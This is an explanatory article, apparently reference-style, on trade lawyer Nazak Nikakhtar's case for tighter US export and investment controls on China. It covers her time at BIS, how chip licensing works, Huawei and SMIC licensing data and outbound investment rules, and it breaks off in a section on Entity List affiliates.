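# Nazak Nikakhtar's case for tighter US export controls on China

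## Who is Nazak Nikakhtar, and how do US export controls work?

Nazak Nikakhtar is an American trade lawyer and economist who argues that the United States should refuse most exports of sensitive technology to China. For about six months in 2019 she ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US controls on dual-use exports and issues licenses for them. Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a chip that can train a chatbot or help design a missile. Since 2021 she has worked at the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, where she chairs the national security practice. She has made her case mostly in testimony to Congress.

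### From trade cases to export controls

Nikakhtar's family immigrated around 1980, when she was a child. She earned degrees in law and economics at Syracuse University and joined BIS in 2002 as an industry analyst. According to FreightWaves' *BIS pockmarked by vacancies*, a trade-press article, she did statistical work there for the government's first official survey of the US biotechnology industry.

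She soon moved to the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes American exports and investigates unfairly cheap imports. In *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar*, Nikakhtar (2023) told a House subcommittee that she helped establish and lead the agency's China/Non-Market Economy Office in 2004, then audited foreign companies for several years. Wiley's press release *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar, Senior Commerce Department Official, Joins Wiley* (2021) gives her title there as senior advisor. The office worked on antidumping cases, in which Commerce decides whether a foreign producer is selling in America below a fair price. Because the Chinese state shapes prices in China, Commerce calculates the fair price for a Chinese producer from costs in other countries instead of the producer's home prices.

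Her later views reflect that background. She believes that Beijing can direct the behavior of any Chinese company, and that an American exporter therefore cannot count on a civilian buyer to stay civilian. The antidumping work relied on a similar premise about the prices Chinese firms charge, which she extends to how they use what they buy.

Nikakhtar practiced trade law from 2007, including several years as a partner at Cassidy Levy Kent. *Prepared Statement of Nazak Nikakhtar* (Nikakhtar, 2019) lists clients in aerospace, steel, aquaculture, high-tech goods, chemicals and minerals. She also ran internal investigations for companies that had signed export compliance agreements with the government, so she knew the controls from the exporter's side too.

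The Senate confirmed her as Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Analysis in March 2018, and she kept that post until January 2021. The assistant secretary works in the International Trade Administration and is Commerce's main contact with American industry. She also led the department's work on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies. In 2019, she held both a job promoting American business and a job restraining some of its sales.

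### Six months at BIS

Accounts differ on when she ran BIS, which matters because the agency made several of its best-known decisions on China shortly after she left.

On June 5, 2019, Nikakhtar told the Senate Banking Committee that she had been at the bureau for three and a half months, which puts her start around February 20. ExecutiveGov's *Nazak Nikakhtar steps down from role as acting undersecretary of industry security* also dates her start to February, but FreightWaves' *Trump nominates BIS undersecretary* dates it to early March. Reuters, in *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (2019), reported that she gave up the role of acting undersecretary on August 29 and that neither she nor the department offered a reason.

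Cordell Hull ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) after Nikakhtar. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Hull (2023) says he was acting under secretary from 2019 to 2020, and the bureau's management page still listed him under that title in December 2020. Nikakhtar spent 2020 on a government-wide review of supply chains. *The China Challenge* (2023), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of a July 2020 hearing, lists her only as assistant secretary. Accounts that put her at BIS in about 2020 are therefore wrong. The confusion may come from her official biographies, such as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Nazak Nikakhtar* (2022), which date her main post from 2018 to 2021 but give no dates for her BIS duties.

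Nikakhtar was formally "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties" of the under secretary who heads BIS. This title reflects the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which limits who may serve as the acting holder of a Senate-confirmed office, and for how long. The limits apply to exclusive duties, which a statute or regulation reserves to that officer alone. A department head can delegate all the other duties to another official, who then does most of the job without being the officeholder or the acting officeholder.

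Two provisions of the Act probably explain why Commerce used the formula for her. An acting official can normally serve for only 210 days after a vacancy opens, and the last confirmed under secretary, Mira Ricardel, had left in the spring of 2018. The Act also generally bars nominees from acting in the post they are nominated for. Reuters and others called her "acting" anyway, which fairly describes the work but was not her title. A Department of Commerce order makes the deputy under secretary the usual stand-in during a vacancy, and FreightWaves identified an acting deputy at the time, so giving the job to Nikakhtar looks deliberate.

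In April 2019, President Trump nominated her to fill the post permanently, and the White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* lists her as Ricardel's successor. At her hearing in June, two senators said they could not advance her nomination until they had seen a report she had contributed to, which called auto imports a threat to national security. She remained the nominee after giving up the duties of the post in August. The Congressional Record (2019) for December 19 lists her among the nominees the Senate kept pending into the new year. The Senate never confirmed her, and the nomination lapsed on January 3, 2021.

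In May 2019, during her tenure, BIS made the major decision to put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and more than 60 of its affiliates on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American goods. How much she contributed to that decision is not on record. A committee of several departments votes on additions to the list, and Huawei was also a matter for the president. Reuters reported that by the end of August companies had filed over 130 applications to sell to Huawei and had received no answers, though Trump had promised President Xi Jinping in June that he would allow some sales.

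Her other documented work was unfinished when she left. She told the Senate that she was leading the revision of the rules to carry out a 2018 export control law and consulting industry on which emerging technologies to control. She also said she had begun working with allies on coordination and on expanding end-use checks, in which US officials visit foreign buyers to see whether they are using items as the licenses allow. In August, companies were still waiting for the proposed technology rules. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that divisions inside the bureau may have hampered her.

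Several measures that readers may associate with the period came later. BIS made its first listings over the repression of Uyghurs in October 2019, tightened controls on Chinese military buyers in April 2020, extended the Huawei restrictions to chips made abroad in May and August 2020, and listed the chipmaker SMIC that December. Wiley's press release credits Nikakhtar with "groundbreaking legal and policy initiatives" at BIS but doesn't name any. Her standing as a critic of the system comes from having worked inside it, though there is little evidence that she changed it.

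### How a chip gets a license

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which gave BIS permanent authority over dual-use exports and required it to improve controls on emerging and foundational technologies. BIS applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR, an export needs a license, qualifies for a license exception, or needs no license.

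If Nvidia, an American company, wants to sell its H200 artificial intelligence chip to a Chinese internet firm, US export controls apply even though the chip is made in Taiwan. They apply through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to items made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. According to Hull, BIS expanded this rule in 2020 because suppliers could keep selling to Huawei after its listing by moving production offshore. BIS has since used the rule against Russia and for advanced computing chips.

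The exporter then has to classify the chip. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items by technical specification and gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number. The H200 falls under 3A090 because its computing performance is above the limits in that entry. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. Each entry lists reasons for control, which the exporter checks against the destination. The H200 needs a license for China, but a sale to a British company in Britain generally would not.

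An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry on the Commerce Control List is classified as EAR99. This category includes most ordinary goods and might include a very simple chip for a kitchen appliance. EAR99 items usually need no license, even for export to China.

That changes with the buyer and the use. Whatever the item, BIS bars or restricts exports for certain purposes, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and exports to certain users. It restricts users mainly through the Entity List, to which it can add any organization it believes is involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. When BIS began the list in 1997, the entries were mostly front companies and people linked to weapons proliferation. By Hull's count, the list had 631 parties based in China by March 2023, including some of the country's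 largest companies. If the buyer in the example were Huawei, even the kitchen-appliance chip would need a license.

Suppose that the internet firm is not on the list, and Nvidia applies for a license for the H200. The application goes to BIS, but under a 1995 executive order the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review it too. If they disagree, the case can go up through a series of committees to the cabinet and finally to the president. These departments can hold up a sale. *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that H200 sales were still under national security review nearly two months after Trump had approved them, and that Chinese customers were holding back their orders.

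BIS sets the review standard in advance for each kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. BIS has applied that standard to military buyers in China since April 2020. Under case-by-case review, reviewers start with no presumption either way. The H200 faced a presumption of denial for China until January 2026, when BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, provided that the sale met certain security requirements. The H200 stayed on the control list and still needed a license, but its chances of approval were much better, which is why arguments about export policy are so often about the review standard.

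BIS can approve the application, deny it, or return it without action, for instance because it contains a mistake or the sale needed no license. An approval usually comes with conditions, and an end-use check may follow. If BIS cannot verify that a foreign company is what it claims to be, it can put the company on a separate Unverified List, and exporters then can't use license exceptions to sell to that company. Since October 2022, BIS can move the company to the Entity List if a foreign government keeps blocking the checks.

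The licensing system depends on BIS answering applications. The ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cited reports that BIS had stopped issuing licenses on time, and asked its leaders to explain, in a letter dated July 29, 2026. An exporter who never gets an answer is in much the same position as one who has been refused, as companies that applied in 2019 for licenses to sell to Huawei found.

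### In whose name she speaks

When Nikakhtar testified in 2023, she noted in the first footnote of her statement that the views were her own and did not represent Wiley Rein or its clients. Still, she works for a firm whose clients have money at stake in these rules. Wiley advises companies ranging from domestic manufacturers to multinationals, in sectors that include steel, aluminum, clean energy and defense. She has advised multinationals on export licenses and on investigations into diverted goods.

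It is hard to say which way this would push her. A steelmaker gains from barriers against Chinese competitors, while a multinational with Chinese customers wants its licenses approved. More complicated rules also bring more work to the lawyers who explain them. But her views predate her time at the firm. Reuters called her a China hawk in 2019, and one of its sources said her focus on security often put her at odds with industry.

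Her tone has sharpened. As a nominee, she promised to seek industry's input and spoke of helping American companies compete globally. By 2023, she was telling Congress that those companies were eagerly handing their innovations to China for temporary revenue, and that their lobbying had hollowed out the rules. The change may be smaller than it looks, because she needed votes as a nominee and so had more reason to be tactful than she did later as a private lawyer.

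### Main public statements

- June 5, 2019: statement to the Senate Banking Committee as nominee for under secretary.
- July 30, 2020: testimony as assistant secretary to the security subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, on economic policy toward China.
- April 2022: testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.
- 2022: testimony to the Senate.
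- May 11, 2023: testimony to the oversight subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This is her fullest statement, and it reprints her Senate testimonies of 2020 and 2022.
- February 2024: testimony to the same commission, her fourth appearance there going by its biography of her, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar, Partner, Wiley Rein LLP*.

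## Why does she want to block technology and investment from reaching China?

American export policy has long relied on an idea specialists call "run faster", in which US companies sell to China and stay ahead of their customers there by spending the revenue on research. Nikakhtar thinks this has failed for decades. In her 2022 Senate testimony, she called for the government to both "block" and "run faster" by denying licenses for critical technology and spending more on innovation at home.

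### The argument against selling and running faster

Nikakhtar's first argument, which she made to the House in 2023, is that Chinese industrial subsidies far exceed anything an individual American company could earn by exporting to China, so a company can't hope to outspend Beijing with its export revenue. She gives no figures for this. The comparison suggests that revenue from China won't be enough on its own to keep America ahead, but it doesn't show that American companies can lose that revenue without harm, because Beijing would go on paying the subsidies either way.

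Her second, more important point is that buying a technology lets the buyer skip the years or decades the seller spent developing it, including all the failed attempts. Her main example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, partly with US-controlled technology, and developing it took 20 years and billions of dollars. She estimates that China's chip industry could reverse engineer the machine within three years of getting one, but she cites nothing to support the estimate.

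Her other example is hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. She says one American company's transfer of chip technology let the Chinese military race ahead of the United States. She doesn't name the company or say what it sold, so it is hard to judge how much the sale mattered.

Nikakhtar also doubts that any civilian buyer in China will stay civilian. Chinese laws on intelligence, cybersecurity and data require companies to hand information to the authorities, and under the state's Military-Civil Fusion strategy they must help the armed forces. The Communist Party also places officials inside private firms.

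Even her opponents take this premise seriously. Kevin Wolf, assistant secretary for export administration at BIS under President Obama, testified at the same 2023 hearing. In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) urged Congress to require a public report on how these Chinese laws affect the US government's ability to judge the risk of diversion. But Beijing's legal power to demand cooperation doesn't show how often it uses that power, or whether a particular product would help the military much.

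Nikakhtar cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's finding that China leads in 37 of 44 key technologies as evidence that "run faster" has failed. The institute's tracker counts highly cited research papers, which indicate scientific strength well but don't reliably show who makes the best products or what American exports contributed.

In 2022 she predicted that, with EUV machines added to its packaging and testing industry, China would be "positioned to dominate the global chip industry likely by 2025." That prediction has held up poorly. In mid-2025 Taiwan's TSMC still had about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and China's SMIC had about 5%, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

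The forecast depended on China getting the machine she most wanted to keep out, and the Dutch government never let ASML ship one there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype, but it had not yet produced working chips. The forecast's failure therefore partly supports her policy.

For the "run faster" half, Nikakhtar backed the Chips Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, on the condition that recipients could not use the savings to expand in China. She also proposed an innovation fund for high-technology industries, financed by tariffs on Chinese goods. Those tariffs had raised well over $100 billion since 2018.

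### What about the companies?

Nikakhtar answers two objections from industry. The first is that strict controls will drive American firms abroad. She replies that no other country offers the same mix of transparent regulation, intellectual property protection, stability and infrastructure. In 2023 she added that Europe had an energy crisis and that Chinese and North Korean aggression was making Asia less stable.

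This is a reasonable answer about where companies put their headquarters and laboratories, but it doesn't address the version of the objection that Wolf (2023) raised at the same hearing in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*. He worries that if foreign manufacturers can't predict how far US rules will reach, they have a reason to remove even harmless American parts and equipment from their products. American suppliers would then lose business even if they stayed in America.

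The other objection is that chip companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research. Nikakhtar says that depending on an adversary is itself dangerous, and that companies can replace the sales at home and in allied countries. She admits that building a supply chain outside China will take time. In the same testimony, she argues that America must keep its share of the market for older chips because that revenue funds research on the next generation. So she accepts that lost sales can hurt research, and her case depends on how quickly companies could find other buyers, which she doesn't estimate.

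Nvidia's H200 chip has since been a partial test. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% surcharge. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) described the expected benefits as a huge market for Nvidia and a world that keeps using American technology, which is close to the old "run faster" reasoning. Two months later Nvidia had sold none, according to the official quoted in *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

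Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was holding back purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry. But Tom's Hardware (2026) noted that Nvidia claimed to have both orders and licenses, and that applications were also stuck at BIS.

If Lutnick is right, Nikakhtar was right to call access to the Chinese market temporary. But his account also complicates her case, because if China is turning down American chips to protect its own chipmakers, it apparently believes buying them would slow those chipmakers down. Selling finished chips may therefore have quite different effects from selling the machines that make them, but she tends to call both technology transfer.

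### Can the United States act alone?

Blocking technology only works if China can't buy the same thing elsewhere, so the usual approach is to act together with allies. Congress has increasingly favored this because, as Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, it keeps other countries from supplying the controlled goods and keeps American exporters from losing out to foreign rivals.

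Nikakhtar thinks insisting that allies adopt controls together causes delay. Europe is more entangled with the Chinese economy than America is, and Japan and South Korea are closer to Chinese missiles, so these countries can't move at the same speed. She wants the United States to go first and trust them to follow. She also points out that a foreign company able to make a product may not be willing to sell it to China, and that its version may be worse than the American one.

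Her evidence is the addition of Huawei to the US Entity List in 2019. American companies complained that foreign rivals would take their sales. Nikakhtar says that allies instead quietly cut back their own sales to Huawei because it was right, though no law required them to. The result, she says, was the "crushing defeat" of Huawei's smartphone business. She argues that Washington would never have acted if it had waited for allies to agree.

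The dates don't fit this story well. Huawei's revenue grew in 2019 and again in 2020. It fell by more than a quarter in 2021, after BIS had extended its restrictions in 2020 to chips made abroad with American technology and Huawei had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. TSMC, Huawei's most important chip supplier, kept taking its orders for a year after the listing and stopped when the 2020 rule required it to.

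Foreign suppliers therefore did face a legal obligation from 2020, and BIS enforced it. Wolf pointed the subcommittee to the largest stand-alone administrative penalty in the bureau's history, $300 million against an American company and its foreign affiliate for shipping foreign-made items to Huawei. Some allied companies may also have pulled back voluntarily, but this is hard to check if they did so without publicity, as Nikakhtar says.

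Huawei's defeat didn't last either. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue was 862 billion yuan, close to the 2020 peak of 891 billion. Nikakhtar could blame gaps in the policy. She had complained that BIS softened the license standard for Huawei in 2020, and that Honor, which was still not on the Entity List, was helping Huawei get American goods.

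Wolf offers a different explanation, which doesn't depend on gaps in the controls. A unilateral control on a commercial product blocks American sellers but lets foreign companies make the sales, and they can invest the income in competing with the Americans. Over time, the control does less to stop China and more to hurt American companies. How long this takes depends on the technology.

He doesn't oppose all unilateral controls, and his argument excludes human rights measures and purely military products. For most other technology he wants "plurilateral" controls, which like-minded countries impose together outside the formal international regimes. His model is the coalition of 38 countries that restricted exports to Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Because those countries control their own products too, a manufacturer gains nothing by removing American parts.

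Wolf also says that Japan, the Netherlands and other allies, even if they want to cooperate, don't have the broad legal powers that ECRA gives BIS. They can't restrict the same range of products, stop their citizens from helping Chinese chipmakers, or list individual companies on broad security grounds. Wolf told the commission in 2024 that no ally will agree to a control whose only purpose is to help American industry. That is awkward for Nikakhtar, who often argues for controls on security grounds and for America's industrial recovery in the same passage.

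Each of them was partly right about chipmaking equipment. The United States restricted exports to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls in 2023. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a later House hearing that the Dutch and Japanese controls still fell short, according to a summary by Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings. He said allied companies were selling China equivalent tools and servicing them on site, which improved Chinese chipmaking and took market share from American firms.

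Washington could respond by applying its own rules to more foreign products, which Nikakhtar favors. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, warns against using too many such controls to force allies to comply. Hull, who ran BIS after her, took a position between hers and Wolf's. He wanted joint controls wherever possible and called export controls a "time-limited solution", useful only if America also keeps advancing faster.

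### Which technologies?

ECRA's mandate covers emerging and foundational technologies, but as Wolf notes, neither Congress nor the administration defined the terms. Nikakhtar described two ways to proceed.

BIS can wait until a technology matures and then define it precisely, as it does for most items on the Commerce Control List, but by then China may already have the technology. A precise definition may also miss something important, or let a developer avoid the control with a small design change. Or BIS can control a broad category early, at the risk of requiring licenses for many harmless exports.

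She uses artificial intelligence as an example of why it is hard to restrict only the dangerous uses of a technology. When a technology is new, nobody knows everything it will be used for, and the methods behind a commercial advance may also be used in weapons or surveillance systems. A rule limited to the dangerous uses known at the time would miss those discovered later.

In 2022 Nikakhtar suggested that, under either approach, BIS should consider requiring licenses only for the riskiest countries and buyers. She was more direct when writing about foreign investment, which depends on the same definitions, and called a broad definition applied to a few countries the most effective and efficient approach. This avoids much of the burden on trade with allies. It doesn't help a company whose harmless product has a large market in China, and Wolf's objection would still apply to a control that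 only America imposes.

Nikakhtar said that BIS had identified only about 50 such technologies by May 2023. The rest fall under EAR99, and she calls it absurd that a new and potentially dangerous technology can therefore get the same treatment as tables and chairs.

She overstates this a little, because some new technologies fit existing entries on the control list, and the restrictions on dangerous uses and listed buyers still cover EAR99 items. She doesn't believe China has ordinary civilian buyers, but for such buyers her description is about right.

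To fill the list faster, she would let companies, universities and government bodies nominate technologies for control. BIS would have to publish a summary of each nomination and explain its decision, which the nominators could challenge before a committee of several agencies.

### University research

Export controls can apply inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California, the law generally treats this as an export to China. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt "fundamental research", meaning scientific work that researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict for proprietary or security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore work on advanced chip design in an American laboratory without a license, as long as the laboratory intends to publish the results.

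Nikakhtar argues that sensitive research should be protected even if researchers intend to publish it eventually. She says students in Chinese state talent programs take part in American research on weapons, supercomputers and semiconductors. Even if students arrive without such ties, Beijing can pressure them to return home with what they have learned.

In 2022 she wanted the government to immediately notify universities that they needed licenses to share controlled technology with anyone who was not a US person. Her narrower 2023 proposal would end the exemption only for countries of concern, in research that relates to or draws on anything on the Commerce Control List. She also wanted BIS to require a license before anyone published the most sensitive technologies. The subcommittee's chairman, Brian Mast, suggested much the same at the hearing, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

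The drawbacks could be large, and she doesn't estimate them. Since President Reagan issued a directive in 1985, the government has generally kept basic research open and classified the exceptions. The Commerce Control List covers large parts of computing, electronics and materials science, so research that "draws upon" it would include much ordinary university work. Laboratories would have to apply for licenses or turn Chinese students away. Most Chinese citizens who earn science doctorates in America stay for years afterward, so some of the people turned away would have worked for American employers.

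The benefit would depend on which half of her proposal Congress adopted. If laboratories still publish, Chinese scientists can read the results. Excluding a student then protects only a head start and practical skill that isn't in the papers, though that skill can matter a lot in chipmaking. Requiring a license to publish would protect more, but it would also withhold the work from American and allied scientists, who need it to check results and build on them. BIS, which she already considers too slow, would decide on the licenses.

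### Investment

Nikakhtar lists four things that can move abroad with a company's investment and that even a complete control list would miss. An American investor may bring a new technology that BIS doesn't yet control. It may pass on operating knowledge that falls below the control thresholds but still helps someone run sensitive machinery, such as a nuclear reactor. It may send engineers, whose later inventions abroad fall outside US jurisdiction. Or it may move the production itself, such as that of batteries, medicines or chips, and leave America dependent on the new factory.

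She therefore asked Congress in 2022 to set up a review of American investment abroad, modeled on the committee that screens foreign purchases of American companies. To show the urgency, she said, without giving a source, that American holdings in companies based in China were worth more than $2.3 trillion at the end of 2020, including $221 billion in artificial intelligence, $21 billion in semiconductors and $54 billion in companies tied to the military.

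These figures measure what Americans owned on one date, at that day's prices, not how much money the companies received. An American who buys Chinese shares on a stock exchange normally pays the previous owner, not the company. The total also changes with share prices. Chinese technology shares had fallen steeply by the time she testified in May 2022, so the holdings lost much of their value even where Americans sold nothing.

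The 11 categories on her list add up to about $627 billion, or 27% of the total, but some must overlap, since a state-owned company can also be a military supplier. The $221 billion for artificial intelligence probably includes big internet companies for which AI was only part of the business.

Foreign demand for a company's shares helps it raise new money more cheaply and lets early investors cash out. But the figures don't measure any of the four transfers that worry Nikakhtar. A small venture investment that comes with an experienced engineer could matter more than a pension fund's billions in listed shares.

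Washington has since adopted much of her idea. President Biden ordered restrictions in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. Congress debated how to go further. CNAS (2024), a security think tank, testified about a Senate plan for mandatory notification and House plans based on sanctions or on whole sectors. According to SIFMA's *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), Republicans at the same hearing worried that a new system would cost too much and take too long.

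In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which wrote the program into law and expanded it. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the act.

| | Nikakhtar's 2022 proposal | Rules in force in late 2026 | Rules proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Security review of transactions | Notification or prohibition | Notification or prohibition |
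| Coverage | Technology, know-how, skilled workers and critical supply chains | Semiconductors, quantum technology and AI | Adds supercomputing, hypersonic systems and biotechnology |
| Countries | Could be limited to the riskiest | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |

Treasury's new proposal would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) called the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

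In other ways it falls short of what she asked for. The program would generally not cover moving a medicine or battery factory to China, or an engineer who simply takes a job there. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would also apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial ones, including stock purchases. Much of the $2.3 trillion she cited would probably fall under that exclusion. Buying shares on an exchange transfers little, so the Treasury's choice is easier to defend than her use of the total.

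The existing rules apply for now. *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), a client alert from Nikakhtar's law firm, gives deadlines of December 7, 2026 for public comments and March 13, 2027 for the Treasury to issue final rules.

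## What does she say is wrong with licensing and enforcement?

Nikakhtar's main complaint about licensing is that BIS almost never rejects an application. Most of her remedies follow from that. She wants BIS to reject applications for China by default, and she wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to get around a rejection.

### How often does BIS refuse a license?

In her 2023 House testimony, Nikakhtar gave five years of totals from BIS's annual reports. In 2021, the latest year she had, BIS handled 41,446 applications for all destinations. It approved 35,630, returned 5,109 without action and denied 707. The approval rate was 86%, or 98% excluding the applications returned without action.

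She put the approval rate for license applications to export to China at "well over 90%". She thinks this is worse than it looks because exports to allies often qualify for license exceptions, so the applications that reach BIS should be for the more sensitive sales. She adds that only 0.7% of American exports to China needed a license.

The 0.7% is weaker evidence than she thinks, because it is a share of what American companies did export and leaves out sales that BIS refused or that companies never attempted. Much of the rest of those exports is soybeans, oil and similar goods that nobody proposes to control. Stronger evidence for her side comes from a review of BIS by the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which found that nearly 98% of the Commerce Control List items that went to China in 2020 went without a license.

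Her approval rate for China is roughly right only if you exclude the applications that BIS returned. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calculated that from 2018 to 2022 BIS approved an average of 92% of China applications without the returned ones and 73% with them. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022) gave 94% for 2020 and 88% for 2021, also excluding returned applications.

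The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is stricter with China than with the rest of the world, but Nikakhtar's figures make it look more lenient because her worldwide approval rate of 86% includes returned applications and her China rate doesn't. A BIS official told the Senate that the bureau had denied or returned about 26% of China applications in 2022, as Shepardson reported for Reuters, which leaves about 74% approved. On the same basis, BIS approved 92.1% of applications for Britain that year. The bureau's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* gives a rate of 91% for Taiwan, with one denial.

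Even the higher figures don't show that BIS is lax. Applying takes months and costs money, so companies usually don't apply when they expect a refusal, as CSET points out. The State Department, which licenses weapons, denied only 0.7% of its applications in fiscal 2021. BIS gave a similar defense in its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), and added that the totals don't reflect the restrictive conditions it may attach to an approval.

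But this defense doesn't show that BIS is strict either. If companies apply only for what they think BIS will grant, a high approval rate means that they guessed its standard correctly, whether that standard is strict or lax. To judge the standard, you would have to know what BIS approved and for whom. Nikakhtar asked for this information, in the form of annual reports broken down by item and type of buyer, plus confidential export data for Congress. That request is much better justified than her inference from the approval rate.

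Brian Mast, who chaired her 2023 hearing and now chairs the full committee, has since published some data of this kind. He used his powers under ECRA to release license records for AI chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved 879,868 from December 2025 through May 2026. Tencent could receive 150,000 of the approved chips and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies.

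The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Nikakhtar also suspects that BIS misuses returns without action. She says licensing officers have sent applications back to avoid a dispute with another department. The exporter may then drop the sale, or go ahead because nobody formally denied the application, which is illegal if the item needs a license.

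The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) gives the official reasons for returning an application, which include missing documents, a request from the applicant, and a license exception that makes the application unnecessary. In the last case, the exporter can ship the goods legally. A return is therefore not a refusal, but BIS officials add the two together when they want to show Congress how strict they are. Nikakhtar wanted BIS to publish the reasons every year, which would be an easy way to settle why applications are returned.

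### Huawei and SMIC

A company on the Entity List can still get a fairly lenient review. Nikakhtar's examples include Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, whose suppliers got case-by-case review for many items. She was even more annoyed that AVIC, a state-owned maker of military aircraft, had a presumption of approval.

According to the House staff review, Huawei faced a presumption of denial only for items that could support 5G networks. For SMIC, the presumption originally applied only to items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, which were then close to the most advanced.

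The Trump administration set both policies. BIS relaxed its licensing standard for Huawei in August 2020, a year after Nikakhtar had left the bureau but while she was still an assistant secretary in the same department. She doesn't mention when the standard changed in her passage on it. The August 2020 rule also extended the license requirement to many more foreign-made goods, so BIS required licenses for more of Huawei's purchases while reviewing some of them under a looser standard.

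Between November 9, 2020 and April 20, 2021, BIS approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth $42 billion for SMIC's, according to Freifeld's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). It denied only 2 of 169 Huawei applications and returned 48, according to JD Supra's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*. Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021) quotes BIS's objection that the figures covered "an arbitrary snapshot in time".

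Exporters estimate these sums in advance for licenses that usually last four years, and many never use the full amount. The sums can't be the value of what American companies shipped, because the licenses for these two companies came to $103 billion in under six months, while all US exports to China in 2020 came to about $125 billion.

The totals also include foreign-made consumer goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) lists exercise equipment and office furniture among the items approved for Huawei. BIS chose those examples, however, so they may not be representative. In early 2022 it approved 192 licenses for listed Chinese companies, and Freifeld reports that 115 of them covered controlled technology.

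BIS's longer record is less one-sided. From 2018 to 2023 it approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving listed Chinese companies, or 67%. The approved applications were worth about $335 billion, only 38% of the total value, and those it denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion. In the first half of 2024 it revoked eight more Huawei licenses. It now reviews applications for SMIC under country-wide limits on advanced chipmaking.

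### Making refusal the default

Nikakhtar wants a presumption of denial for every company on the Entity List, and for sensitive technology going to anyone in China. The House staff review backed a similar policy and argued that it would cost little, because licensed exports of controlled goods to China were worth only $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1% of all American exports there.

BIS's answer is close to Wolf's argument about unilateral controls and has a basis in law. Since 1969, Congress has required the government to consider whether buyers can get a comparable product abroad before it restricts an export.

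A presumption of denial may also be weaker than it sounds, because neither ECRA nor the EAR defines it. The House staff describe an application to supply a company that BIS had listed over repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the item was unrelated to the reason for the listing, and the license was approved despite the presumption and the State Department's concerns. The staff wanted a definition under which BIS would refuse in almost every case. Without one, Nikakhtar's remedy leaves a lot of discretion to officials she doesn't trust.

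### Affiliates, and the case of Honor

BIS has traditionally applied an Entity List entry only to the organization it names. SenseTime, which sells surveillance technology, told investors that its entry had no material effect on its business, and its lawyer argued that the entry covered only its Beijing company.

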